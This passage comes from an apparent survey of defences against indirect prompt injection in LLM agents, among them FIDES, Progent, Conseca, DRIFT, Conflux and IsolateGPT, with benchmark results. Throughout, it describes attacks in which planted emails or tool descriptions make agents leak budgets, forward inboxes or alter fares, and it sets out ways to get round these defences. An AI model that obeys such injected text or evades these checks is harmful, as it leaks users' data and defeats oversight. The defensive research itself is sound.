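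These gaps give an attacker much less control than an ordinary prompt injection would. Mallory can make steps fail or hide search results to influence which of the possible steps the planner takes, but she cannot give it new instructions, such as an order to send her the budgets. Ending the run whenever a step with untrusted inputs fails would reduce her influence further, although she could then stop the errand altogether.

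### The 2024 tests of f-secure

Wu and colleagues tested f-secure on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 indirect prompt injections meant to cause direct harm or steal data. An ordinary agent using GPT-4 Turbo, a model since replaced, carried out 28.7% of the basic attacks and 44.5% of the strengthened ones. f-secure stopped all of them, both with GPT-4 Turbo and with three other models. This result is unsurprising because the researchers labelled every tool output as untrusted, so the planner read none of the injections.

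Wu and colleagues tested f-secure's usefulness on three sets of small tasks, such as typing out a word with a separate tool for each letter, or answering questions from related database tables. With GPT-4 Turbo, f-secure completed all of the typing tasks and 95.2% of the database tasks, compared with 90.5% of the database tasks for the ordinary agent. But the researchers labelled every tool output in these tasks as trusted, so the monitor had nothing to withhold. The results show that a model could plan in the five-field format, but we can't tell from them how many tasks it would fail if it could no longer read untrusted data. With GPT-4 Turbo, the monitor's checks took less than half a millisecond per step, while the model took about 2.5 seconds to write the step.

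### FIDES: who may read the data, and how to inspect it

FIDES, the Microsoft planner that Costa and colleagues built in 2025, addresses two limits of f-secure. f-secure tracks only integrity (how much the user trusts a piece of data), and its planner can never act on an untrusted fact. FIDES also tracks confidentiality (who may see the data) and gives the planner a controlled way to get information from untrusted text.

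A confidentiality label in FIDES can be the set of people who are allowed to read a document. When the agent combines documents, only people who could read all of them may read the result:

{Ann, Bob, Carol} ⊔ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

These labels support two main policies. Under the first, the agent may make a consequential tool call only if the decision to make it, and its arguments, come from trusted information. Under the second, it may send data only to people allowed to read it. The second policy limits the damage even if Mallory has taken control of the planner. She could make it try to email her the budgets, but the call would fail because she is not allowed to read them. Only the first policy prevents harmful calls that leak nothing, such as deleting a file.

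The simplest way to apply the policies is to keep one label for the agent's whole conversation. Once the agent has read an untrusted email, the conversation is untrusted, and the first policy blocks every consequential call from then on. FIDES avoids this by hiding data selectively. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's label with the conversation's, and replaces the field with a variable only if showing it would make the conversation less trusted or more confidential. The planner might therefore see an email's date but only variable names for its subject and body. In Willison's design, the planner receives only variable names for all tool results, including those it could have read safely.

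The planner can use a variable as an argument without reading it, and the value keeps its own label. A policy can then set different rules for different parts of a tool call. For example, a policy for sending messages might require the recipient and the decision to send to be trusted, but allow untrusted text in the body.

Sometimes the planner needs to know what a hidden email says. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to check the latest three emails for a meeting request and add any requested meeting to the calendar. The planner asks a quarantined model whether there is a request, limits the answer to true or false, and reads that answer. If it is true, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the details into a variable, which it passes to the calendar tool without reading. An attacker could invent a meeting and choose its details, but could not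 direct the planner to a different tool.

Under a strict policy, even this one untrusted bit would block the calendar entry. FIDES therefore records the type of each value in its label, with types ordered by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string

A policy can accept an untrusted true-or-false answer but reject an untrusted sentence. Accepting the answer is an *endorsement*, a decision to treat untrusted data as trusted after a check. Here the check ensures that the answer is either true or false, but does not establish that it is correct.

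### A weaker guarantee than noninterference

Costa and colleagues do not claim full noninterference for FIDES. They prove a property called *explicit secrecy*, in which the sequence of tool calls is held fixed. Let g describe what a particular sequence of calls does to all the data the agent can reach, and write d₁ =ₗ d₂ if two versions of that data agree on everything public. The property requires that

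if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

So for any given sequence of calls, changing the secrets cannot change anything public. But the secrets may still affect which sequence the agent follows, and anyone who can observe the calls may learn about the secrets that way. Dongol's program, which sends an attacker 1 or 0 depending on a private note, leaks this way. The proof also treats the model as deterministic and leaves out side channels such as the timing of calls.

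Costa and colleagues accept the weaker property because once an agent had read something secret, such as a confidential file, full noninterference would forbid nearly every call with a public effect, even calls unrelated to the secret. Earlier security tools for web browsers and Android phones made the same compromise.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. AgentDojo has no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. These labels are probably better than those in a real deployment, where nobody knows in advance which fields attackers will use.

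An ordinary agent without policies carried out 152 attacks. FIDES without policies carried out 21, because the planner could still choose to read untrusted variables directly. With policies on, AgentDojo's checks recorded three successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues discounted all three after inspecting them and reported zero. They discounted attacks on the various planners for three reasons: the policy had blocked the call, the policy permitted the action, or the attack had altered some text without changing which tools the agent called. In the last two cases, a real attacker might still have got what they wanted.

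The table shows the share of legitimate tasks completed when there is no attack. The middle column is for the simple approach, which uses one label for the whole conversation.

| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | One label for the conversation, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
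| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the simple approach, but far fewer than the undefended agent. In the banking and Slack settings, more than 40% of the tasks are data dependent, like the budget errand. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are designed to prevent. The tested version of FIDES left out the restriction to true-or-false and similar answers because Costa and colleagues thought most AgentDojo tasks did not need it, so the results do not show how well that form of inspection works.

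Other failures came from GPT-4o's mistakes. It confused variable names, and in one Slack task it fetched a list of channels it did not need, which made the conversation untrusted. Travel is the exception in the table because the policies let many travel tools run after the agent has read untrusted data, as long as nothing confidential leaks. The policies rarely blocked the simple approach there, while FIDES still had to work with variables. With OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Across all four settings, switching to o1 widened FIDES's lead over the simple approach from 8 to 16 points.

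An agent can reason badly without breaking a guarantee about information flow, as one successful banking task shows. The user asked for a password change if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The transaction's description was untrusted, so FIDES hid it from the planner. The planner judged the transaction by its large amount alone and changed the password without reading the description, which was the most informative part of the record. This broke no rule, because the amount came from a trusted field.

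### Stopping taint from spreading to everything

The middle column of the table shows how over-tainting limits an agent even when nobody is attacking. In the workspace setting, the share of tasks completed fell from 75% to 37%. The cautious rule assumes that everything the model has read influences everything it writes next. After the model reads one untrusted email, all of its later output is labelled untrusted, even output the email didn't affect. The older security literature calls this problem *label creep*. FIDES deals with it by keeping untrusted text out of the conversation, while other researchers have tried to work out which inputs affected the output.

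Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, test whether the model could have produced much the same output without the less trusted documents. Let C be all the documents in front of the model, y its output, and C_L the documents whose label is L or more trusted. In their language-model tests, they accept L as the label if

perplexity(y given C_L) − perplexity(y given C) ≤ λ

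Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under the model. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the text's tokens, so a lower perplexity means a more likely text. The developer chooses the tolerance λ.

Suppose the model has read all three budget emails and proposes to warn the manager about marketing. The warning is about as likely without Mallory's email, so removing that email hardly changes the perplexity. The system then runs the model again on the two trusted emails and returns the new output with a trusted label. Now suppose the model proposes to send the budgets to Mallory. Removing her email lowers the average token probability from 0.8 to 0.1, which raises the perplexity from 1.25 to 10. This rise exceeds any reasonable tolerance, so the output keeps its untrusted label and a policy can block it.

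The second run makes the trusted label safe even if the perplexity test is wrong, because the text returned as trusted comes from a model that was given only trusted documents. The method also avoids testing every combination of documents. Twenty emails have about a million subsets, but with two labels the system has to test only one, the set of trusted emails. With more labels, the search is certain to find every suitable label only if adding a document never makes the output less likely. This assumption can fail with real models, and the system may then keep a stricter label than necessary.

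On tests that included agent conversations, Siddiqui and colleagues' method found exactly the right label in at least 75% of cases. In over 85% of the agent conversation cases, it gave a more permissive label than a baseline that asked the model to predict the label itself. They measured how well the system assigns labels, so the results don't show how many tasks an agent would complete or how it would fare under attack.

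*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a screener to pick out the parts of the conversation relevant to the model's next step before the model writes it. The system joins the labels of those parts and masks anything whose label is more restrictive than the joined label. The model then chooses its next tool call using what is left. If the policy forbids that call under the joined label, the system asks the user for approval. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants the agent to find a Lamington cake recipe and buy the special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from an untrusted web page, so the system asks the user to approve the purchase.

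Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that identifies the relevant parts of the input. The other uses a small open model to measure the attention from the output to each part, and a trained classifier turns these measurements into a decision.

A screener's mistake does not necessarily let an attack through, even if an injection causes it. If the screener wrongly ignores Mallory's email, the system masks it and the agent lacks information it needs. If the screener wrongly includes the email, the joined label becomes untrusted and the policy requires approval, so the user gets an unnecessary question. These questions could still lead to harm, because a user who faces too many may approve a bad call without reading it.

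On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. The experiment had no real users to give approval, so RTBAS refused any call that needed it. Under attack, it completed nearly as many tasks as an undefended agent, losing less than 1% with the language-model screener and 3% with the attention screener. Without attacks, the losses were 10% and 7.4%, respectively. Task completion was much lower in the Slack setting, where the agent often has to read an untrusted website and act on it. RTBAS completed only 22% of those tasks with the language-model screener and 33% with the attention screener. The attention screener's results also call for some caution, because Zhong and colleagues trained its classifier on 40 cases from AgentDojo.

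The RTBAS paper also includes 37 new tasks that test for accidental leaks of private data in shopping, payments and flight booking. A system that asked for approval before every call asked unnecessarily in about 30% of cases, compared with 8% for RTBAS with the language-model screener. The extra model calls roughly doubled the cost of a banking task, from 1.5 to 3.2 cents, and the time it took, from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds.

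RTBAS depends on correct labels as much as f-secure and FIDES do. In one workspace test, RTBAS did not track a possible injection in a document that was labelled trusted because the user had written it.

A third method leaves the agent's loop largely as it is and analyses each step before the tool runs. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the record of a run like a computer program. The software, developed at ByteDance, splits each step into parts such as the model's reasoning, the tool's name, its arguments and its output, and graphs which parts depend on which. If the agent decides to download a code repository, for example, the graph should show whether the decision came from the user's request or from a file the agent had just read. A registry adds security information about each tool and data source. A type system then looks for forbidden flows, using rules to derive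 and check labels across the graph.

Some of these dependencies are explicit in the record, such as the link between a tool and its output. The software has to infer others, because the record does not show why the model chose a particular call. A missed link could make an injected call look as if it came from the user. The security of FIDES and RTBAS does not rest on such inferences, because they hide or mask the untrusted text. Wang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 3% on AgentDojo and a loss in utility of about 1%. That is a good trade for many users, but a measured reduction in attacks does not guarantee that untrusted text had no influence.

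The difficulty may lie partly in having only two labels, trusted and untrusted. DAPLab's *GIF* (2026), a project at Columbia University, starts from the fact that any token a language model reads can influence any token it writes, so a system with two labels soon marks everything as untrusted. The project proposes measuring how strong the influence is. A developer could then ignore very weak influences, but would have to decide how much influence an attacker may have over a payment or an email before the software blocks the action.

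## Limiting tool calls with a written policy

FIDES and CaMeL keep untrusted text away from the planner, so a developer has to rebuild the agent around that separation. A less intrusive design lets the planner read Mallory's email. The planner may follow her instructions, but ordinary software checks every tool call against a written policy before running it.

A written policy is checked against tool calls because they are the only way an agent can affect the outside world. They are also structured, so code can test a call's name and arguments against a rule and give the same result every time, whereas software can't reliably judge the agent's free-text reasoning. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the agent as a black box that may contain one model or several. Developers can add the system with a few lines of code. Users of a finished product can instead route its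 tool calls through a proxy, but the proxy can't check tools built into the product.

A check on tool names alone is too coarse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which least privilege can apply, including which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, and which arguments the call may contain. AgentDojo includes a defence that works only at the first level, by removing every tool the request doesn't seem to need. Shi and colleagues found that this defence completed fewer tasks than Progent and let more attacks through. The budget errand requires the email tool, so the defence would have to keep it, and Mallory could misuse it.

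### Rules and default denial

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names one tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern.

When the agent calls a tool, Progent checks that tool's forbid rules first and blocks the call if one matches. Otherwise, it allows the call if an allow rule matches. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call, so a missing rule may stop the agent from finishing a task but does not help an attacker. After blocking a call, Progent can end the run, ask the user what to do, or return an error message. Shi and colleagues mostly use the error message, which contains the reason for the block and an instruction to continue with the user's task.

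Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model drafts them. It writes the first policy from the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, before the agent has read any outside data.

### How a policy changes during a run

The first policy is sometimes too strict. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". Until the agent opens that email, nobody can tell which tools the task requires. Progent therefore lets a model revise the policy after each tool call, in two stages. The model first sees the request and the call, but not the result, and decides whether the result could justify a change. If so, it reads the result and writes a new policy. An injection in the result can fool the model at this second stage.

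For this reason, Progent does not simply accept the new policy. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a *narrowing* if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an *expansion* if P′ allows even one call that P does not, however many others it removes. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, makes the comparison. A call belongs to A(P) if it matches at least one allow rule and no forbid rule. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that P′ would accept and P would reject. If there are none, the new policy takes effect at once. If the solver finds some, the policy needs approval.

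Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink, a property that Shi and colleagues call *monotonic confinement*. In their example, the policy goes through five versions:

| Policy | Calls it allows | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | Search for Alice's email | Drafted from the user's request |
| P₂ | Also read recent emails, look up the user's Slack details and send Slack messages | Alice's list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack |
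| P₃ | The same, but Slack messages only to the handle `alice` | The lookup returned the user's own handle |
| P₄ | The same as P₃ | An email contained an injection, but the policy did not change |
| P₅ | The same as P₃ | No new permission needed |

The change from P₁ to P₂ is an expansion, so it takes effect only after approval. The change to P₃ is a narrowing, so it needs no approval. The agent then reads the 20 most recent emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the inbox to `eve@evil.com`. The model that revises the policy may detect the injection and propose no change. If it proposes permission to send email, the solver detects an expansion and the approver can refuse. If no permission is proposed or the approver refuses, the agent's attempt to email Eve matches no rule and fails. The agent then posts the summary to the user's Slack as planned.

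The solver cannot distinguish a legitimate expansion from a malicious one. P₂ and the permission to email Eve both originate in an email, and both allow something new, so the approver has to know that the user wanted Alice's instructions followed and not Eve's. P₂ also briefly allows Slack messages to anyone, which does no harm here because the agent looks up the handle before it reads the inbox. If it had read the inbox first, an injection there could have made it send a Slack message to an outsider without any further expansion.

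An organisation can add its own fixed rules, called *generic policies*, which Progent applies before the policy for the task. Shi and colleagues claim that the two together never allow more than the generic policy does:

A(P_generic, P) ⊆ A(P_generic)

This does not follow from their procedure. If the generic policy has no rule matching a call, the task policy decides and may allow it. Their AgentDojo tests relied on this, because the generic policy allowed only read-only tools and many tasks required the agent to send or pay something. Under the procedure, no task policy can undo an explicit forbid rule. An organisation that wants a firm limit should therefore write it as a forbid rule, since leaving a tool unmentioned lets a model decide.

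### The budget errand under a policy

The budget request already implies both of the tools that the agent needs. If the model drafting the policy knows the manager's address, the first policy might look like this in simplified form:

```
allow search_email  when query = "budget"
allow send_email    when to = "manager@company.example"
```

Unlike a fixed list of calls, this policy suits a data-dependent task, since it permits the warning without requiring it.

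Suppose the planner follows the instructions in Mallory's email and calls `send_email` with her address. The call matches no rule, so Progent blocks it and the agent returns to the errand. If the email also causes the updating model to add her address to the policy, the solver finds that the new policy allows a call the old one would have rejected, and the update needs approval.

Mallory still has more influence than the single bit she had over the CaMeL-style program. The second rule doesn't restrict the body of the message, so she could dictate what the agent tells the manager. She could also make it send the same warning 50 times. A stricter rule could require the body to be one fixed sentence, and she could then decide only whether and how often the agent sends it. Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

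If the user wrote only "the manager", the model may not have the address. It could omit the `send_email` rule and request an expansion later, or leave the recipient open and narrow the rule after looking up the address. The second choice is risky because narrowing needs no approval. Mallory could write that the manager's address has changed to hers. If the model acted on this, it would restrict the agent to emailing Mallory, and the solver would accept the change because the old policy already allowed emails to her. Monotonic confinement would hold, but the agent could still send her the budgets.

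### What Progent's tests measured

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. The corresponding rates on ASB were 70.3% and 3.9%. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as without the defence.

These main tests automatically approved every expansion, so they did not test the approval safeguard. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user who agrees to everything. It is a fair worst case for the approver, but it disables monotonic confinement. The low rates therefore show that GPT-4o usually wrote sensible policies and that code enforced them, but not how well people would distinguish a useful expansion from a malicious one.

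The AgentDojo results under other settings help separate the parts:

| Setting | Treatment of expansions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | 39.9% |
| Initial policy only | The policy never changes | 2.5% |
| Auto-approve | Software accepts all of them | 1.0% |
| Auto-deny | Software refuses all of them | Slightly below auto-approve |
| Manual approval | A careful person reviews each one | 0% |

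The initial policy alone removed about 94% of the successful attacks. This is encouraging because the model writes that policy before any injection can reach it. An initial policy also suits AgentDojo, where many requests are clear enough for a model to predict which tools it will need. Updates improved security even when software approved every expansion of the policy, probably because most updates narrowed it by specifying details such as a recipient.

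For the manual result, Shi and colleagues generously assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow the agent to send money to an unrestricted list of recipients and would reject a malicious address. The reviewer also checked the initial policy, so the 0% does not come from reviewing expansion requests alone.

Only 6% of policy updates were expansions. This share suggests a light burden for the user, but it does not measure how many requests a person would see in a day's work. The generic policy for AgentDojo also allowed non-sensitive read-only tools from the start, which may have prevented some requests.

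Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because such attacks fall outside Progent's scope. They also corrected the results of one Slack attack by hand, because the benchmark counted a blocked call as a success.

Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The model drafting the policy reads the attacker's descriptions along with the legitimate ones. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust reduced attack success to 0%.

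Progent still reduced attack success when the agent used a different model. With Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without a defence and 0.5% succeeded with Progent. When other models wrote the policies for an agent using GPT-4o, the attack success rate stayed below 5%.

A low attack success rate does not show how tight a policy is, because a benchmark tries only some of the calls the policy allows. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites two benchmarks that examine this more directly: Ajar measures how much privilege a defence leaves open, and in AuthBench, models must write the smallest sufficient set of permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed criteria for such systems, and recommends also measuring wrongly blocked calls, delays and the burden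 on users.

### Who writes the policy and who can loosen it

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, Google, 2025) describes Conseca, another system in which a model writes a policy for each request and ordinary code enforces it. The policy model may read only the request, the tool documentation and context the developer has chosen to trust, such as file names and known email addresses. The planner reads everything, unlike in Willison's design, which isolates the planner.

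For example, Alice asks the agent to answer her urgent work emails. The policy lets it send messages only from Alice's account, only to work addresses, and only with "urgent" in the subject. It forbids deleting email. Each rule comes with a reason in plain English, which a person can read before or after the run. The rules use text patterns, which are easy to get wrong. A pattern that searches for "@work.com" would also accept `mallory@work.com.example`. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that simpler conditions, such as a required ending, might avoid some of this complexity.

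Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model. The agent completed 14.0 tasks on average without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed none under a fixed policy that banned every change, and 12.2 under one that banned only deletion. Banning only deletion did not stop the agent from obeying an email that told it to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This was a small demonstration with one planted instruction, and Tsai and Bagdasarian call the results preliminary.

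Conseca does not update its policy during a run, so an injection cannot loosen it. But a policy model that is never given the manager's email cannot determine which tools are needed for the request "do what my manager's email asks". Progent handles this difficulty by expanding P₁ to P₂. Conseca also checks each call separately. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that a hijacked planner could predict the policy and reach a harmful goal through a series of calls that each look harmless. Progent's rules about a single call's name and arguments have a similar weakness, since they do not count earlier calls.

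DRIFT (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model decide whether to loosen the limits. A planner first writes the shortest sequence of tools that should complete the request, along with a checklist for their arguments. If the agent later departs from that sequence, another model classifies the new tool by whether it only reads, changes data, or interacts with outside parties. The system approves read-only tools automatically. For the other two types, a model compares the request with the sequence of tools and judges whether the new call still serves the user. If it doesn't, the system asks the user. A separate model looks for injected instructions in each tool result and removes those it finds.

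Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time to an agent using GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo:

| Configuration | Tasks completed without attacks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed sequence and checklist | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| With model-approved changes | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| With removal of injected text | 57.3% | 1.4% |

Letting a model approve changes recovered most of the lost tasks but more than doubled the number of successful attacks. Removing injected text made attacks less successful again, but it relies on a model recognising an attack. No solver limits what these models may approve, so DRIFT has no equivalent of monotonic confinement. Automatically approving reads is also risky, because a call that only fetches a web page can leak a secret in the address it requests, just as the `ping` command leaked keys from Claude Code.

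DRIFT's narrower questions may suit weak models better. In Li and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time with Progent and 1.7% with DRIFT. With GPT-4o-mini, Progent's figure rose to 9.4%, while DRIFT's was 1.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that rewriting a policy is open-ended and needs a capable model, whereas sorting a tool into one of three groups is easy. The size of the gap is uncertain because they were comparing a rival with their own system and apparently used an earlier version of Progent.

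*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a later system in which software compares each call with a structured plan and sends only the calls it flags to a reasoning model. Routine checks are therefore predictable and take little compute, but the model still decides the difficult cases.

AgentSpec starts with rules that people write. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) designed it as a general safety language for agents that run code, control household robots or drive cars, so prompt injection is only one of its possible uses. A rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. This one applies to bank transfers:

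```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

A rule can let the agent send $100 to the user's son Bob when the user requests it, but require the agent to ask first if the recipient is a different Bob. A rule can also stop the agent, make it take a specified action, or have a model examine the situation. An attacker might influence the model's examination, because a language model is again making the decision.

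AgentSpec intervenes only when a rule matches, so calls that no rule covers go ahead. The quality of the rules therefore matters more than under default denial, which would block those calls. Wang, Poskitt and Sun report that rules written by people stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions. When OpenAI's o1 wrote rules for household robots, 95.6% of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 71.0% of all hazardous actions.

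| System | Who writes the policy | What checks a call | Who can loosen the policy during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, plus optional fixed rules by people | Code | The approver, which may be a person or an automatic setting |
| Conseca | A model that reads only trusted context | Code | Nobody |
| DRIFT | A model that reads only the request | Comparison with the plan, then a model if the call departs from it | A model, or the user if the model refuses |
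| AgentSpec | People, or a model whose rules people review | Code, with an optional review by a model or the user | No built-in procedure |

### Permissions of everyone who influenced an action

All four systems check whether a call suits the task or breaks a rule, but not whether the people whose text led to the call had the right to make it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) designed *Conflux* to check for that right. It uses the permissions an organisation already keeps for its staff and systems, so nobody has to write a new policy for each request.

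They call anyone who can supply information to the agent a *principal*, whether a person or another agent. For a proposed action a, let C be the set of all principals whose information influenced it, including those who influenced its arguments. Conflux allows the action only if

every principal u in C has permission to perform a

Suppose Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status given in Ben's report. Because the status comes from Ben, Conflux lets the agent update the record only if Ava and Ben are both allowed to update it themselves. If the report was written by Mallory, who is not allowed to update the record, the agent may not update it either, even if her report is honest. Conflux therefore does not need to decide whether the report contains an injection.

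Buckley and Schroeder de Witt argue for using information from outside the model. Their argument compares two runs in which the model reads exactly the same text. The person who wrote the text has permission for the action that follows in one run but not in the other. A fixed rule that looks only at the text must give the same answer both times, so it will either allow an unauthorised action or block a legitimate one. To decide correctly in both runs, it would need a reliable record of who wrote the text.

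The drawback is that each new principal can only reduce what the agent may do. Suppose the user of the budget agent wants it to enter any overspend in the company's accounts. Once the agent opens Mallory's email, she counts as an influence on its next action. She has no permission to edit the accounts, so Conflux blocks the entry, even if the figure came from a colleague. This is the same restriction as Biba's. The agent could avoid it by entering a colleague's figure before opening Mallory's email, or by reading her email in a separate branch of the run. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this *exposure planning*. It doesn't help if a single action has to combine her data with a colleague's.

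They prove that no action covered by the rule exceeds the authority of anyone who influenced it, under five conditions. Every action must pass through the check, the software must apply the rule correctly, and the set of principals must be known and not empty. The action must also match the approved one, with permissions still current when it runs. The fifth condition, an accurate record of every influence, is the hardest to meet. For example, an attacker who controls a mail gateway could deliver one genuine message and suppress another that contradicts it. The record would name the author of the delivered message but not the attacker, who influenced the agent by choosing which message it received.

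The theorem covers whether an action is authorised, not whether it is wise or harmless. If Ben may edit customer records, he can hide an instruction in his report that makes the agent add false information to one. The theorem also doesn't cover messages, because Conflux handles them through separate rules on visibility and consent. Those rules would therefore apply to the email to the manager in the original budget errand.

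The evidence so far is mostly mathematical. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt ran AgentDojo only on tasks that read data, so the runs do not show whether Conflux stops harmful actions or how many legitimate ones it blocks. A separate simulation without a language model included 208 tasks that the agent could complete safely. The software refused 35 of them when it treated everyone who might have written a document as its author, and none when authorship was authenticated. In both cases, it blocked all 48 attempts to exceed someone's authority, whereas a check on the requester's permissions alone let all 48 through.

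Authorship records, like f-secure's sender labels, have to stay with text when someone copies it. If Ava pastes Mallory's text into a document that lists only Ava as its author, the agent can act on Mallory's instructions with Ava's permissions.

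## Running tools and applications in separate compartments

Execution isolation splits an agent up, whereas a written policy restricts an agent that still has access to every tool. Each application gets its own model instance, memory and permissions, so an injection that takes over one application cannot directly read another's data or use another's tools. Operating systems and web browsers made a similar change once they had to run software from many sources. Chrome, for example, runs different websites in separate processes.

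Isolation also addresses the threat of malicious tools, which f-secure leaves out because it treats all tools as trusted. Assistants such as ChatGPT can load applications from outside developers, which consist mainly of a description in ordinary language and the web addresses the model uses to access them. Without isolation, the assistant reads the descriptions of all its applications together, so a dishonest developer can include instructions about a competitor's application.

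### IsolateGPT's hub and spokes

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant, originally called SecGPT, that was built to contain such applications. The paper's lead author, Yuhao Wu, is not the Fangzhou Wu who led the work on f-secure.

The user talks to a central *hub*, and each application runs in a *spoke*, a separate process with its own language model and memory. The hub's planner, also a language model, chooses which applications to use based on the request and the application descriptions. Messages between the hub and the spokes pass through *operators*, which are ordinary software. The operating system restricts each spoke's process, and an application can send network requests only to its own web domain.

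Suppose the user wants to email a report that is stored on a cloud drive. The email spoke's model determines that the task requires a file, and the spoke's operator requests a file-retrieval function from the hub. The hub finds an application that offers this function and returns the format for the request and the reply, with a temporary identifier in place of the application's name. The email spoke sends its request, the hub relays it to the cloud drive's spoke, and the reply comes back the same way. The user must approve the request for the function, the message to the cloud drive and the reply.

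The operators drop messages in the wrong format, but they cannot detect whether free text is malicious, so the user has to read it. To help, the hub compares each request with the plan it made before any application ran. If the plan did not include the requested application, the approval dialog shows a warning. Users can approve a type of exchange once, for a session or permanently, but they cannot permanently approve irreversible actions such as sending an email or making a purchase.

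Wu, Roesner and colleagues demonstrate the benefit with two invented taxi applications, Quick Ride and Metro Hail. Quick Ride's description contains an instruction to add $10 to every Metro Hail fare. An assistant without compartments followed the instruction. In IsolateGPT, the instruction reached only Quick Ride's model, which never handled Metro Hail's fare. A spoke without an application compared the two fares. Because that spoke reads both replies together, an instruction hidden in one reply could still bias the comparison unless the format or the user stopped it.

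Isolation can also prevent accidents. In another test, the user told a medical application about recent heart surgery and later booked a flight. The travel application's description included a request for any personal information already on record, and the assistant without isolation sent the application the user's medical history. IsolateGPT required the user's permission before sharing anything, and the user refused.

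### Tests of IsolateGPT

Wu, Roesner and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on an undivided version, both using GPT-4. About two-thirds of the attacks came from InjecAgent, the benchmark later used to test f-secure, and the rest tried to steal data from the assistant's memory. On average, 20.2% succeeded against the undivided version. Against IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached an approval dialog, which always included a warning. The test involved no real users, so the success rate could range from zero if users heed every warning to as much as 7.6% if they approve everything.

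IsolateGPT completed as many tasks as the undivided version on three sets of tasks that required applications, and answered 95% of the questions about related database tables. The f-secure team (Wu and colleagues) later repeated these tests with other models and got worse results. The system answered 66.7% of the database questions with GPT-4 Turbo and 57.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while an ordinary agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 100%. IsolateGPT is a rival to the f-secure team's own system, but the gap suggests that the original finding may not hold for every model.

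The delay depends mostly on how many applications a request needs:

| Type of request | Undivided version | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No application | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One application | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several applications | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Several applications working together | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

Wu, Roesner and colleagues emphasise that the extra time was under 30% for about three-quarters of the requests. But 42 of the 103 requests used no application, and requests that needed several applications took about twice as long. The tests granted every permission automatically, so the times exclude the time a person would spend reading each dialog.

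### When the injection stays inside one application

The budget errand shows the main limit of this design. The f-secure team gave SecGPT this errand with Mallory's message in the mailbox. The model that read her message also had the tool for sending email, so the injection did not need to cross into another application. The hub's plan already included reading and sending, so SecGPT classified the email to Mallory as a normal part of the task. The user authorised it, and Mallory received the budgets.

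Wu, Roesner and colleagues excluded attacks within a single application, so this result does not contradict their claims. It does show how little the warning covers, because the hub checks whether the task calls for an application but does not check whether the email is going to the right person.

Putting reading and sending into separate spokes would not solve the problem, because the plan would still include both. The f-secure team's clinical file errand supports this. It uses file tools as well as an email tool, and the sentence planted in the medical studies still made SecGPT send the merged file to the attacker. Isolation works best when the attacker needs an application that the user's task doesn't.

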